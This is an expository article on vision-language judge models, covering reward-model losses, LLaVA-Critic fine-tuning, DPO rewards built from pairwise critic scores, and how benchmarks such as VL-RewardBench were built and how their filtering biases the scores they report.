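# Improving vision-language judges: critic training and alternative scoring methods

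## How vision-language judges work and how they are tested

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read charts and answer questions about pictures. They also use them as judges, which evaluate other models' answers to such requests. Some judges are ordinary VLMs given a suitable prompt. Others, usually called critics, have been specially trained on examples of evaluation.

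Vision-language judges are needed for questions that have no answer key. A program can grade a multiple-choice answer but not a paragraph about a street scene. People can grade the paragraph, but they are slow. For *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) employed more than 50 annotators for two months to compare answers about images and videos, and a question with long answers took over eight minutes on average.

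Developers use judges for several purposes, most obviously to rank models by the verdicts their answers receive. Another use is Best-of-N selection, in which a model generates N answers to a question and the developer keeps the one the judge rates highest. Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested this in *VL-RewardBench*, using eight answers per question from LLaVA-OneVision-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on a set of college-level exam questions about images. When OpenAI's GPT-4o chose among the eight, accuracy rose from 35.7% to 52.5%.

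A judge can also supply the reward in training, so that another model learns to produce answers the judge scores highly. *VLRMBench* (Ruan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) adds another use, filtering training data before training begins. The judge's mistakes probably do the most harm in these uses, because the new model learns them. *VideoRewardBench* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) points out that a simple rule can replace the judge where it can verify the answer; open-ended questions and safety still need a judge.

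### Preference pairs and reward models

Vision-language judges are trained and tested on preference pairs. Each pair consists of one prompt and two answers, with the better answer labeled "chosen" and the worse one "rejected". An answer may be rejected because it contains a factual error, or because people liked the other one more even though both are correct. In testing, the judge receives the answers without the labels, and its verdict is then compared with them.

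A model that evaluates answers in this way is also called a reward model, even if no one trains on its output. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) divides reward models into those that output a number, those that output text, and those that output both.

A scalar reward model returns a number and no text. Its developers take a pretrained model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with a layer that returns a single value r(x, y) for a prompt x and an answer y. They then train it on preference pairs with the loss

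loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

y_w is the chosen answer and y_l the rejected one. If the two scores are equal, the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by two points, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it trails by two points, the loss is 2.13. Only the difference enters the formula, so a score of 3.1 means nothing by itself. It means something next to the 2.4 that another answer to the same prompt received.

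A generative reward model writes its verdict as ordinary text, usually with reasons. Any VLM can do this when prompted, so most early tests concern this type. Its verdicts can vary between runs, so a developer can sample several on the same pair and keep the most frequent one (majority voting). Voting doesn't help with a scalar model, because it returns the same number every time.

A semi-scalar reward model writes a critique of an answer and then outputs a score. Zhang and colleagues trained one, MM-RLHF-Reward-7B, using annotators' comments on answers. The comments were accurate but terse, so GPT-4o expanded them into critiques. One output layer learned to write such critiques, and another learned to score an answer given the prompt and critique. The scoring layer was trained on the critiques expanded from human comments, but in use it depends on critiques the model writes itself, which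 may be wrong.

The choice of output is separate from the choice of scoring pattern. In pointwise scoring, the judge rates each answer alone and the higher rating wins. In pairwise comparison, it sees both answers together and names the better one. Pointwise scoring is more widely used for reward models in general, according to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), and it needs fewer judgments when there are many answers. Choosing among eight answers takes eight ratings, while comparing every pair takes 28 comparisons. Pairwise comparison also cannot rate a single answer, but it lets the judge see directly how the answers differ.

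### A worked example

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) includes an example with a photograph of a traffic light. A sign with arrows pointing left, straight ahead and right hangs between two red signals. The question is how many directions a car stopped at this light could take once it turns green. The chosen answer gives three and names them, while the rejected answer gives two. The verdicts that follow are invented.

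With pointwise scoring on a scale from 1 to 5, a judge that reads the sign correctly might give the three-direction answer a 5 and the other a 2, which ranks the pair correctly. A judge that can't make out the sign might give both answers a 4, since both are fluent and plausible. The evaluator then has to decide how to count the tie. The accuracy formula in *Elephant in the Room* (2024), a study of reward models for text, credits a pair only if the chosen answer scores strictly higher, so a tie is an error. Other rules can give noticeably different results. If a judge ranks 60 of 100 pairs correctly, ties on 20 and gets 20 wrong, its accuracy is 60% under the strict rule, 70% if each tie counts as half a point, and 75% if ties are excluded.

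In pairwise comparison, the judge sees both answers at once, labeled A and B, and compares them twice, with their positions swapped the second time.

| Verdict when the correct answer is A | Verdict when the correct answer is B | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | Correct in both orders |
| B | A | Wrong in both orders |
| A | A | Position bias toward the first answer |
| B | B | Position bias toward the second answer |

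Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. A single run cannot reveal it, because the judge in the third row looks competent if the correct answer happens to come first. Evaluators therefore shuffle the order across a test set. This stops the bias from systematically inflating the score, but many verdicts can still be right by chance. For example, a judge that decides half of all pairs correctly on their merits and answers A on the rest has an expected accuracy of 75% with shuffled order, because A is the correct answer in half of the remaining pairs. If the evaluator instead requires the right verdict in both orders, the judge scores 50%. Majority voting over several randomly ordered runs leaves the expected accuracy at 75%, because the vote still has only a 50% chance of being right on the pairs where the judge always answers A.

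Some outputs contain no usable verdict. Yasunaga and colleagues' prompt tells the judge to end with the letter A or B in double square brackets, and a program searches the text for it. A judge may discuss the answers at length without printing the letter, or decline to choose. This happens even with strong models. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave Google's Gemini 8,256 pairs and obtained 7,751 judgments. If 900 of 1,000 outputs contain a usable verdict and 630 of those verdicts are correct, accuracy is 70% of the usable outputs or 63% of all pairs. A critic that has only learned to follow the required format will score higher on the second measure without judging any better.

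### Accuracy, macro average and chance

Accuracy, or overall accuracy where a test has several parts, is the share of pairs on which the judge's verdict agrees with the label. When the judge must choose between two answers, random guessing gives 50% on average, so every accuracy figure should be compared with that chance level. An accuracy of 60%, for example, is only ten points above chance.

A score well below 50% suggests that the judge systematically prefers the wrong kind of answer, or that the scoring rule counts ties and unreadable outputs as errors. Chance can move a score further from 50% on a smaller test. For a judge that guesses, the standard error is about 3.8 percentage points on 170 pairs and 0.7 points on 5,211.

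Test sets usually mix several kinds of task in unequal numbers. Macro average accuracy is the mean of the accuracies on each task category, so each category counts equally. Suppose a test has 900 pairs of image descriptions and 100 pairs of mathematical solutions. One judge gets 80% of the description pairs and 40% of the mathematics pairs right. Its overall accuracy is (720 + 40) / 1,000 = 76%, while its macro average is (80 + 40) / 2 = 60%. A second judge that gets 70% right in each category scores 70% on both measures, which puts it behind the first judge on overall accuracy but ahead on macro average.

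The overall score and the macro average also differ in real results, and either can be higher. Li and colleagues measured 29.6% overall and a 36.5% macro average for LLaVA-OneVision-7B, against 67.2% and 62.5% for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. A gain reported on one measure therefore cannot be compared with a baseline reported on the other.

### Multimodal RewardBench

Yasunaga and colleagues assembled 5,211 triplets of prompt, chosen answer and rejected answer in six domains: general correctness, general preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and visual question answering. Their method varied by domain. For captions and open-ended instructions, two models from a pool of six answered each prompt. Three annotators marked each answer as correct or incorrect and then compared the two. The researchers discarded pairs if all three annotators disagreed or the majority saw no difference.

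For knowledge and mathematics, they sampled ten answers from a single model and paired one that reached the right result with one that did not. Using the same model for both reduces the chance that a judge can pick the winner by its style. Subject experts, paid $250 an hour, then checked the reasoning behind the right result and found it flawed in about 40% of the examples.

Experts labelled a little under half of the benchmark's pairs, although it is known as expert-annotated. They labelled the 2,421 general, knowledge and mathematics pairs. The labels for coding, safety and visual question answering come from the source datasets or from automatic checks.

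In early 2025 the best judges were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, tied at 72.0% accuracy, with GPT-4o at 71.5%. These models are now several generations old, so the figures are a historical baseline. All three exceeded 85% on visual question answering, where the answers are short and the wrong one is often another option from the question. None passed 66% on code or 61% on recognising hateful memes. Short visual questions make up 23% of the set, and without them Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy drops to about 68%. Some small open models did far worse than chance on the bias questions, which show a person and ask, for instance, whether he or she is rich or poor. The correct answer is that it is impossible to tell from the picture. Meta's Llama-3.2-11B picked that answer in 20.9% of cases.

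The public release omits the 500 hateful-meme items because of licence terms, so later work uses 4,711 triplets, the number given in *DT2IT-MRM* (2026). Those items were among the hardest, so leaving them out raises scores slightly, from 72% to roughly 73% for the two leading judges. A newer critic that scores one point above the original figures may therefore be no better than those judges.

### MM-RLHF-RewardBench and Acc+

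MM-RLHF-RewardBench is much smaller, with 170 answer pairs. Zhang and colleagues sampled ten examples from each category of their MM-RLHF dataset, which covers images, video and safety. Human annotators had ranked several answers to each example, and the pairs come from these rankings. The researchers report both ordinary accuracy and Acc+, the share of examples on which the judge orders every pair correctly.

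Acc+ is a strict measure because a judge must order every pair correctly. Three ranked answers give three pairs, so a judge that is right on 80% of pairs, with independent errors, gets all three right only 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The chance level also falls from 50% to 12.5% for a judge that tosses a coin for each pair, and to about 17% for one that assigns random scores, since three answers can be ordered in six ways. Acc+ penalises a judge that separates the best answer from the worst but misorders the ones in between.

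GPT-4o scored 74% on accuracy and 50% on Acc+, while LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored 24% and 7% without critic training. Zhang and colleagues then trained LLaVA-OneVision-7B in several ways. With only a scoring layer, it reached 75% and 50%, level with GPT-4o. Training it to write the annotators' brief comments before scoring gave 79% and 57%, and training it to write the expanded critiques gave 85% and 67%. When they gave the finished model human critiques in place of its own, it reached 93% and 87%, so most of the remaining error on this test came from the critiques rather than from converting them into scores.

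The sequence is persuasive, but it rests on about fifty examples, so a single example moves Acc+ by about two points. The training data and the test also come from the same dataset. The trained model beat GPT-4o on that test, but on VL-RewardBench, which others built from different sources, it averaged about 50%, against 62.4% for GPT-4o. The model has learned something, but its result on the first test may overstate how well it judges in general.

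### What prompting alone achieved

The case for training critics goes back to the disappointing performance of prompted judges, which Chen and colleagues first documented broadly in 2024. They collected 4,414 images with instructions from 14 datasets, gathered about 17,000 answers from six VLMs, and compared the verdicts of eleven judges with those of human annotators, who were six of the paper's own authors. The judges worked in three formats: scoring an answer from 1 to 5, comparing two answers with a tie allowed, and ranking a whole batch. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) still uses all three formats.

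OpenAI's GPT-4V was the best judge throughout. In pairwise comparison it agreed with the annotators on 63.6% of pairs with ties included and 77.3% without them. Its scores were less convincing, since their average correlation with human scores was 0.490, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Gemini's correlation was 0.304, largely because it scored nearly everything around 4 and rarely gave a 1 or 2. Scores that cluster like this produce the ties described above.

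Chen and colleagues also ran each judgment six times. GPT-4V returned the same verdict in more than half of the runs for 67.5% of the pairs. Gemini's scores were that consistent in 5.4% of cases. Position also affected verdicts. When the ranking prompt contained the sequence "ABCD" as an example, the open model LLaVA copied it as its verdict in 88.2% of cases. Padding answers without changing their meaning raised their scores on a five-point scale by 0.6 points with GPT-4V and 0.75 with Gemini.

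When the researchers withheld the picture on a sample of 425 pairs, GPT-4V still agreed with the annotators on 86.8% of the pairs without ties. With a detailed written description of the picture, it agreed on 87.8%. This comparison is loose, because without the picture GPT-4V returned a verdict on only 355 of the 425 pairs, and the ones it skipped may have been the hard ones. Even so, many pairs in the sample could apparently be decided from the wording of the answers, so high agreement with human labels is weak evidence that a judge has examined the image.

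Chen and colleagues added three steps of analysis before the verdict, which reduced invented details in the judges' reasoning but also reduced their agreement with people. On pairs without ties, GPT-4V's agreement fell from 80.6% to 72.8%, and Gemini's from 72.3% to 37.7%. The researchers attribute the drop to misreadings of the image in an early step that carry through to the verdict.

Larger models are not always more consistent judges, at least for text. In a recent comparison, *RMGAP* (2026) prompted Qwen3-235B, a model with 235 billion parameters, to rank lists of answers. It reached 69.77% pairwise accuracy but only 16.34% ranking consistency. A scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters had almost the same accuracy, 69.97%, and a consistency of 57.95%.

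## LLaVA-Critic: fine-tuning a model on written evaluations

The most direct way to improve a prompted judge that scores badly is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce many examples of good evaluations. A stronger model can write these examples, so the method needs little new human annotation, but the trained judge may also learn the stronger model's mistakes.

In *Prometheus-Vision* (2024), Lee, Kim and colleagues made an early attempt to train a judge on written evaluations. They had GPT-4V write feedback and scores for about 150,000 answers to questions about 5,000 images, then trained the open model LLaVA-1.5 on this data to rate one answer at a time. Each example included a rubric that stated what an answer must do to earn each score from 1 to 5. The data contained about 15,000 different rubrics, so the model had to learn to apply whatever criteria a user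 supplied.

In *LLaVA-Critic*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a critic for pointwise scoring and pairwise comparison. They started from the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-OneVision, and released the data, the training code and both critics. Some of the same researchers later reused the pairwise data for reinforcement learning.

### The training data

The dataset, LLaVA-Critic-113k, has about 113,000 evaluation samples on 46,000 images, and 72,782 of the samples are pointwise. Xiong and colleagues took questions from eight multimodal datasets and answers from 13 models, which gave them good and bad answers to similar questions. They borrowed evaluation prompts from seven benchmarks for open-ended questions. GPT-4o scored each answer using one of these prompts and gave reasons for the score, so the target score in every pointwise sample comes from GPT-4o.

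The other 40,100 samples are pairwise, and their labels come from more varied sources. Xiong and colleagues drew the pairs from three existing datasets that recorded which answer was better.

| Source of the pairs | Number | Origin of the preference |
|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback, one answer clearly better | 20,000 | GPT-4V's ratings |
| VLFeedback, ties | 5,000 | GPT-4V's ratings |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 9,400 | Human comparisons |
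| RLHF-V | 5,700 | Human corrections |

People supplied the preference for about 38% of the pairs. The RLHF-V pairs are unusual because annotators rewrote the faulty passages of a model's answer, and the rewritten version counts as the better one. The two answers are often nearly identical apart from the corrected details, so length and style are weak clues to which is better. The tied pairs are there to teach the critic when to call a tie, since one answer wins in every other pair.

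For the pairwise samples, GPT-4o received the known preference and wrote a justification for it. This keeps the human label where there is one, but GPT-4o had to defend the label even when it would have picked the other answer. Such a justification can be fluent and still cite the wrong detail in the picture. The critic learns to write the same kind of justification, so its stated reasons are weak evidence of how it reached a verdict.

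The researchers also wrote 30 templates for the pairwise prompts. Training on varied wording makes the critic less likely to fail when a user phrases the request differently.

### What the critic learns to predict

Each training sample is one long sequence containing the material a judge would receive in use, followed by the evaluation the judge should produce.

| Part of the sequence | Pointwise sample | Pairwise sample | Counts toward the loss |
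|---|---|---|---|
| Image and question | Yes | Yes | No |
| Answers to evaluate | One | Two | No |
| Reference answer | In some samples | In some samples | No |
| Evaluation prompt | Criteria from a benchmark | One of 30 templates | No |
| Verdict | A score | The better answer, or a tie | Yes |
| Reasons | Written by GPT-4o | Written by GPT-4o | Yes |

The training uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss for language models. If the verdict and reasons together contain T tokens (words or pieces of words) t₁ to t_T, and c stands for everything that comes before them, then

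loss = −(1/T) Σ log p( t_k | c, t₁, …, t_(k−1) ).

The model reads the image, the question and the answers, but the loss is computed only on the verdict and the reasons. The loss is higher when the model gives a lower probability to the next token in that text.

Most of the training signal comes from the wording of the reasons, although users mainly care about the verdict. If the verdict is one token and the reasons take another 99, raising the probability of the right verdict from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the loss on that token from 0.69 to 0.11, but lowers the average loss over the whole sequence by less than 0.006. Writing reasons may still help the critic judge better, because the critic has to connect the score to something in the image. But if the template puts the verdict first, the reasons cannot influence the verdict, since the model generates text from left to right.

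The loss also treats a mistaken evaluation by GPT-4o exactly like a correct one. Nothing in it refers to the truth about the image.

### Agreement with GPT-4o

Xiong and colleagues first tested whether the critic's scores matched GPT-4o's. They collected various models' answers to questions from open-ended benchmarks, had both judges score the answers, and computed Pearson's r, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line.

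| Base model | r before critic training | r after critic training |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.364 | 0.732 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 0.634 | 0.754 |

Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one set of scores that a linear fit to the other explains. For the 7B model, this share rises from 13% to 54%. The larger model gains much less, from 40% to 57%, because its scores already tracked GPT-4o's fairly closely.

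After training, the 7B critic agrees with GPT-4o more than the untrained 72B model does, and almost as much as the trained 72B model does. A plausible explanation is that much of what the critic learned was how GPT-4o uses the scale, such as how much to deduct for a missing detail or when to give full marks. The 72B model could already infer some of these conventions from the prompt. The 113,000 training examples are unlikely to have made a 7B model better at interpreting images than a model ten times its size. Learning GPT-4o's scoring conventions is still useful for building a cheap replacement for it, which was one of the researchers' goals.

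Two features of the test favour the critic. Its training prompts came from the same group of benchmarks, so it was trained on the kind of evaluation it was tested on. Pearson's r also ignores constant differences. If GPT-4o gives four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the critic gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, r is 1 even though every pair of scores differs. This second feature probably matters little here, because Xiong and colleagues found that the critic's distribution of scores and its average score for each answering model were also close to GPT-4o's.

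### Agreement with people

A high correlation with GPT-4o would mean less if people disagreed with both judges, so Xiong and colleagues used human votes from WildVision, a website where users submit an image and a question, see answers from two anonymous models and pick the better one. On pairs without ties, where chance is 50%, critic training raised the 7B model's accuracy from 64.0% to 72.2%. GPT-4o did not supply these labels, and the improvement is hard to explain as copying GPT-4o's scoring scale, because choosing the better of two answers doesn't require a scale.

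It is also hard to say how much of the improvement came from GPT-4o, because the pairwise training data included about 15,000 human preferences, and the critic may have learned something about human taste directly from them.

The third test used Chen and colleagues' MLLM-as-a-Judge set, whose prompts were not part of the critic's training. The 7B critic's scores had a correlation of only 0.314 with human scores, about the same as the 0.304 Chen and colleagues had measured for Gemini and well below GPT-4V's 0.490. The critic's scores account for roughly 10% of the variance in human scores, compared with 54% of the variance in GPT-4o's scores.

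Imitation alone should produce some of this gap. If a critic copies its teacher imperfectly, and its deviations from the teacher are unrelated to what people think, then its correlation with people equals its correlation with the teacher multiplied by the teacher's correlation with people. GPT-4V's correlation of 0.490 with people can roughly stand in for GPT-4o's, since both models come from the same developer and had similar roles. The product is 0.732 × 0.490, or about 0.36, which is close to the measured 0.314. This suggests that the critic is a fairly faithful copy of a teacher that itself agrees only moderately with people.

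The calculation is only a plausibility check. The 0.732 comes from familiar prompts, and the critic may follow GPT-4o less closely on unfamiliar ones. The two tests also differ in their images, questions and the models that wrote the answers. Isolating the effect of the labels would require training two critics on the same answers, one with GPT-4o's scores and one with human scores, and testing both on the same set.

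A developer who trains a critic on GPT-4o's labels and then measures its agreement with GPT-4o will see the score rise as the critic learns to imitate GPT-4o, whether or not GPT-4o is right. More data of the same kind can bring the critic closer to GPT-4o, but it can't correct a mistake that GPT-4o makes consistently. For example, if GPT-4o overrates long answers, a critic that copies it perfectly will overrate them too.

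The labels can still be useful, because an untrained 7B model is a poor judge and a moderately good teacher can teach it a lot. Li and colleagues report that critic training raised a 7B judge's accuracy by 14.7 points on VL-RewardBench, whose labels do not come from LLaVA-Critic's researchers.

### Turning comparisons into one reward per answer

Xiong and colleagues also used the critic to improve another model's answers. They did this with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on preference pairs. DPO makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, and it measures both changes against a frozen copy of the model called the reference. For an image and question x, a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the loss is

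loss = −log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) ] ),

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference and β controls how far the model may move away from it. The formula has the same shape as the loss for a scalar reward model, with the log ratios in place of the reward scores. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and the model becomes twice as likely to write the chosen answer and half as likely to write the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63.

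DPO needs to know which answer is which, and the critic supplies that information. For each question, the model in training writes K answers. The critic then compares every answer with every other in both orders, which takes K × (K − 1) judgments. When it sees answer i first and answer j second, it produces a relative score a_ij, which rates answer j with answer i as the baseline. The reward for answer i is

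r_i = Σ a_ki − Σ a_il,

where the first sum runs over all other answers k and the second over all other answers l. The first sum adds up the scores answer i received when it stood second. The second sum adds up the scores its rivals received when answer i stood first.

This invented example has three answers. A relative score of 1 means the second answer is as good as the first, and a higher score means the second is better.

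| Shown first | Shown second | Relative score of the second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | Answer 2 | a₁₂ = 1.1 |
| Answer 2 | Answer 1 | a₂₁ = 1.3 |
| Answer 1 | Answer 3 | a₁₃ = 0.8 |
| Answer 3 | Answer 1 | a₃₁ = 1.6 |
| Answer 2 | Answer 3 | a₂₃ = 0.9 |
| Answer 3 | Answer 2 | a₃₂ = 1.5 |

The rewards are

r₁ = (1.3 + 1.6) − (1.1 + 0.8) = 1.0

r₂ = (1.1 + 1.5) − (1.3 + 0.9) = 0.4

r₃ = (0.8 + 0.9) − (1.6 + 1.5) = −1.4.

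Answer 1 becomes the chosen answer and answer 3 the rejected one. DPO never sees answer 2.

The critic in this example has a position bias. When it compares answers 1 and 2, it prefers whichever comes second. An evaluator who recorded only the winners would find the pair inconsistent and learn nothing from it. The formula still gives a preference, because answer 1 gains more from coming second (1.3) than answer 2 does (1.1).

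The minus sign removes the bias. Suppose the critic adds a bonus b to every answer in second place. Each reward then contains K − 1 bonuses with a plus sign and K − 1 with a minus sign, so they cancel. The example has a bonus of 0.2 in every row, and subtracting it from all six scores leaves the three rewards unchanged. The cancellation fails if the bonus depends on the answer. A critic that favours second place only when the second answer is long will still give long answers too much reward. The formula also doesn't correct errors unrelated to position, such as misreading a sign in the image.

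Averaging over many comparisons also makes the reward less sensitive to one odd judgment. The number of judgments needed increases with K, from six for three answers to 20 for five. Best-of-5 selection can use the same rewards, but every user request then requires 20 judgments as well as five answers.

DPO ignores the size of the gap between two rewards. In the example, the best and worst answers are 2.4 points apart, but a pair only 0.1 apart would get the same weight in training. When all the answers to a question are about equally good, the critic's choice of best and worst may be mostly noise. The researchers could have dropped such pairs by setting a minimum gap, but that would have left fewer training examples.

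### Results as a source of rewards

Xiong and colleagues took questions and images from LLaVA-RLHF and ran three rounds of this procedure. After each round, the improved model wrote new answers for the critic to compare, so the training pairs reflected the model's current output. Both sizes of LLaVA-OneVision improved on all six open-ended benchmarks used. The researchers named the resulting models LLaVA-OneVision-Chat.

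For comparison, the researchers repeated the training with the reward model from LLaVA-RLHF, which had learned from human preferences. LLaVA-Critic produced larger gains overall, which they took as a promising sign for learning from "superhuman feedback".

The comparison does not fully support that conclusion. The LLaVA-RLHF reward model was built on an earlier generation of VLMs and trained on far fewer examples, so its rewards may have been worse for reasons unrelated to who labelled the data. LLaVA-Critic was also trained on the human preferences in LLaVA-RLHF, so its training data mixed human and AI labels. The result is a good reason to prefer LLaVA-Critic as a tool, but it is weak evidence on whether AI feedback is better than human feedback.

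A fairer test of critic training uses the untrained LLaVA-OneVision as the judge and keeps the rest of the procedure the same. The trained critic gave better rewards, but its advantage was small on some benchmarks. This is not very surprising, because DPO uses only the best and worst of several answers, and a mediocre judge can often tell those two apart even if it misorders the ones in between. Where the advantage is small, most of the improvement over the original model must come from the DPO procedure, and a developer could have gotten it without training a critic.

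The benchmarks may also overstate the improvement. GPT models generally score the answers on open-ended benchmarks of this type, and LLaVA-Critic learned its standards largely from GPT-4o and GPT-4V. A model trained to score well with the critic may therefore also score higher on the benchmarks, partly for qualities that people would not value. Human comparisons of answers from before and after DPO would help show how much of the gain comes from such qualities.

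## Pointwise and pairwise critics on VL-RewardBench

*LLaVA-Critic* reports tests run by the team that built the critic. Li and colleagues then tested it on their own benchmark, VL-RewardBench, whose answer pairs they had chosen for difficulty. The critic beat its base model, which had no critic training, by 14.7 points in pointwise scoring and 9.2 points in pairwise comparison. These gains are large, but how much we can conclude from them depends on how Li and colleagues chose the pairs.

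### Construction of the benchmark

VL-RewardBench has 1,250 preference pairs, although later studies such as *Rationale Matters* (2026) count 1,247.

| Category | Pairs | Source datasets | Filtered with small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 183 | VLFeedback, WildVision | Yes |
| Hallucination | 749 | POVID, RLAIF-V, RLHF-V | Yes |
| Reasoning | 318 | MMMU-Pro, MathVerse | No |

The general pairs are answers to everyday requests about images. The hallucination pairs test whether a judge notices when an answer describes something that isn't in the picture. The reasoning pairs are answers to college-level exam questions and math problems.

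The five general and hallucination datasets already had preference labels, from human votes, human corrections or AI ratings. In POVID, the rejected answer is a correct description with errors inserted. The five datasets together supplied about 100,000 pairs, according to Li and colleagues' conference slides.

Four small models then judged each pair three times, with the answers in random order. They were LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.6-7B, Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B-si, a single-image version of the model from which LLaVA-Critic was trained. A pair stayed in only if each model's majority verdict was wrong, which left 3,785 pairs. Li and colleagues reasoned that a pair that four different models misjudge probably exposes a weakness common to VLMs. Selecting pairs that the best model of the day got wrong would have produced a test that soon went out of date.

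Three of the paper's authors checked the remaining pairs, spending about 65 seconds on each, and two more reviewed the result. They discarded pairs with a wrong label, pairs in which both answers were wrong, and pairs that differed only in style. This left 932 pairs, about one in four. A high discard rate is to be expected. A judge that is right about a mislabelled pair is counted as wrong, so the filter collects labelling errors along with difficult pairs. The annotators could see each pair's original label, which may have made them more willing to accept it.

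For the reasoning pairs, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered the questions, and Li and colleagues paired answers whose lengths differed by less than 10%. Given the reference solution, GPT-4o proposed which answer was better in each of the 1,204 resulting pairs. After human checks, 318 pairs remained.

One of the benchmark's examples asks how many sinks and mirrors a public restroom has. The chosen answer gives three of each. The rejected answer gives two sinks and four mirrors, then adds sensor taps and a row of hand dryers. Qwen2-VL-7B, Llama-3.2-90B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all preferred the rejected answer, and Claude praised its additional details.

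### What the filter does to scores

Li and colleagues also tested six judges on random pairs from the same five preference datasets, drawn in the same proportions as in the benchmark. The last column below is the mean of the general and hallucination categories, because the random pairs include no reasoning questions.

| Judge | Role in the filter | Random pairs (%) | Filtered pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
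| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Sibling of a filter model | 66.6 | 26.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Filter model | 66.5 | 25.3 |
| InternVL2-8B | None | 67.3 | 38.3 |
| Molmo-7B | None | 62.8 | 31.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | None | 96.0 | 53.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | None | 95.2 | 61.6 |

The Gemini results are good evidence that many of the filtered pairs are difficult. The filtering used neither Gemini model, yet both fell by more than 30 points. If the small models had failed only by chance or because of their own quirks, the Gemini models should have stayed near 95%.

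Some small models also score lower because they were used to filter the benchmark. On random pairs, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2-8B are within a point of each other. On filtered pairs, InternVL2-8B is 12 to 13 points ahead of the other two. Li and colleagues do not discuss this gap, but the filter is an obvious explanation, because it removed every pair that Qwen2-VL-7B or LLaVA-OneVision-7B-si judged correctly. The size of the effect is uncertain. Phi-3.5-Vision, which also wasn't used in the filter, scored only 22.4% on hallucination, and its accuracy on random pairs is unknown.

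Qwen2-VL-7B's own result shows that the benchmark's filter partly selected for chance errors. The benchmark includes only general and hallucination pairs that the model had misjudged. When Li and colleagues retested it without further training, this time with five votes per pair, it got 31.6% of the general pairs and 19.1% of the hallucination pairs right. Some of its original errors had been close calls, and a share of these came out right on the second attempt. Any group selected for its failures tends to improve like this when measured again.

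### Perception and reasoning errors

While checking the filtered pairs, the annotators recorded what was wrong with each rejected answer. They tagged 895 pairs, and 531 of the tags are existence errors, in which the answer mentions an object that isn't there. Another 184 are recognition errors, such as misread text or a misidentified scene, and the rest are mainly wrong attributes and counts.

The judges were wrong more often on existence and recognition pairs than on reasoning pairs. GPT-4o-mini was wrong on 67.9% of the existence pairs and Qwen2-VL-7B on 80.9% of the recognition pairs, while the average error rate on reasoning was 41.8%. Li and colleagues conclude that basic perception limits judges more than reasoning does.

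Their data do not support this well. Every pair with a perception tag had passed the filter, and no reasoning pair had. The random pairs come from the same sources as the perception pairs, and all six judges scored higher on them than on the reasoning pairs. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 95.2% on random pairs and 64.2% on reasoning pairs, and LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored 66.6% and 57.1%. Without the filter, reasoning looks like the harder task. This comparison is also confounded, because the reasoning pairs consist of answers of similar length from strong models, which are hard to tell apart. Still, the ranking of error types reverses when the selection changes, so it is weak evidence of what judges find difficult in general.

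Li and colleagues also found that larger models improve more on perception than on reasoning. Qwen2-VL's error rate on counting fell from 74.1% for the 7B model to 55.9% for the 72B model, while reasoning errors fell by only 6.0 points on average across model families. The filter exaggerates the improvement on counting too, because Qwen2-VL-7B helped select the counting pairs and the 72B model did not.

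### Correlation with Best-of-8 selection

A benchmark made of unusual pairs can still be useful if it ranks judges in the right order. To test this, Li and colleagues had six judges use pairwise comparisons to pick the best of eight answers to each question in MMMU-Pro, the set of exam questions that also supplied part of the reasoning category. Judges that were more accurate on VL-RewardBench improved the final answers more, with a correlation of 0.946 for answers by Qwen2-VL-7B and 0.914 for those by LLaVA-OneVision-7B.

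With only six judges, these correlations are imprecise. The usual approximation gives 95% intervals of about 0.58 to 0.99 for the first and 0.40 to 0.99 for the second. The relationship is very likely positive, but it could be much weaker than the point estimates suggest. It may arise simply because a judge that can solve an exam question itself will recognise the right answer among eight, and the same general ability should help it on VL-RewardBench.

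Specialised training can break such a relationship, because it may raise the benchmark score without raising general ability. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, studied this with scalar reward models. They left a Qwen3-VL model unchanged and trained only a small scoring layer on its internal states, using captions and altered copies of them. Among these reward models, a model's rank on the benchmark did not predict how well it did at Best-of-N selection.

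They then retrained the scoring layer on the answering model's own mistakes, which automatic checks had identified. Selecting captions with the new layer lowered CHAIR, a measure of how often captions mention objects absent from the image, by 5.1 points. The new layer was less accurate than the old one on VL-RewardBench, so a developer choosing by benchmark score would have kept the old layer, even though it was worse at avoiding invented objects.

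### The critic experiment

For the test of critic training, Li and colleagues used the released weights of LLaVA-Critic and its official prompts for both scoring patterns.

| Judge | General (%) | Hallucination (%) | Reasoning (%) | Macro average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, all pairs | 32.2 | 20.1 | 57.1 | 36.5 |
| Pairwise critic | 34.3 | 47.7 | 60.0 | 47.4 |
| Pointwise critic | above 41 | 56.8 | below 60 | 52.9 |

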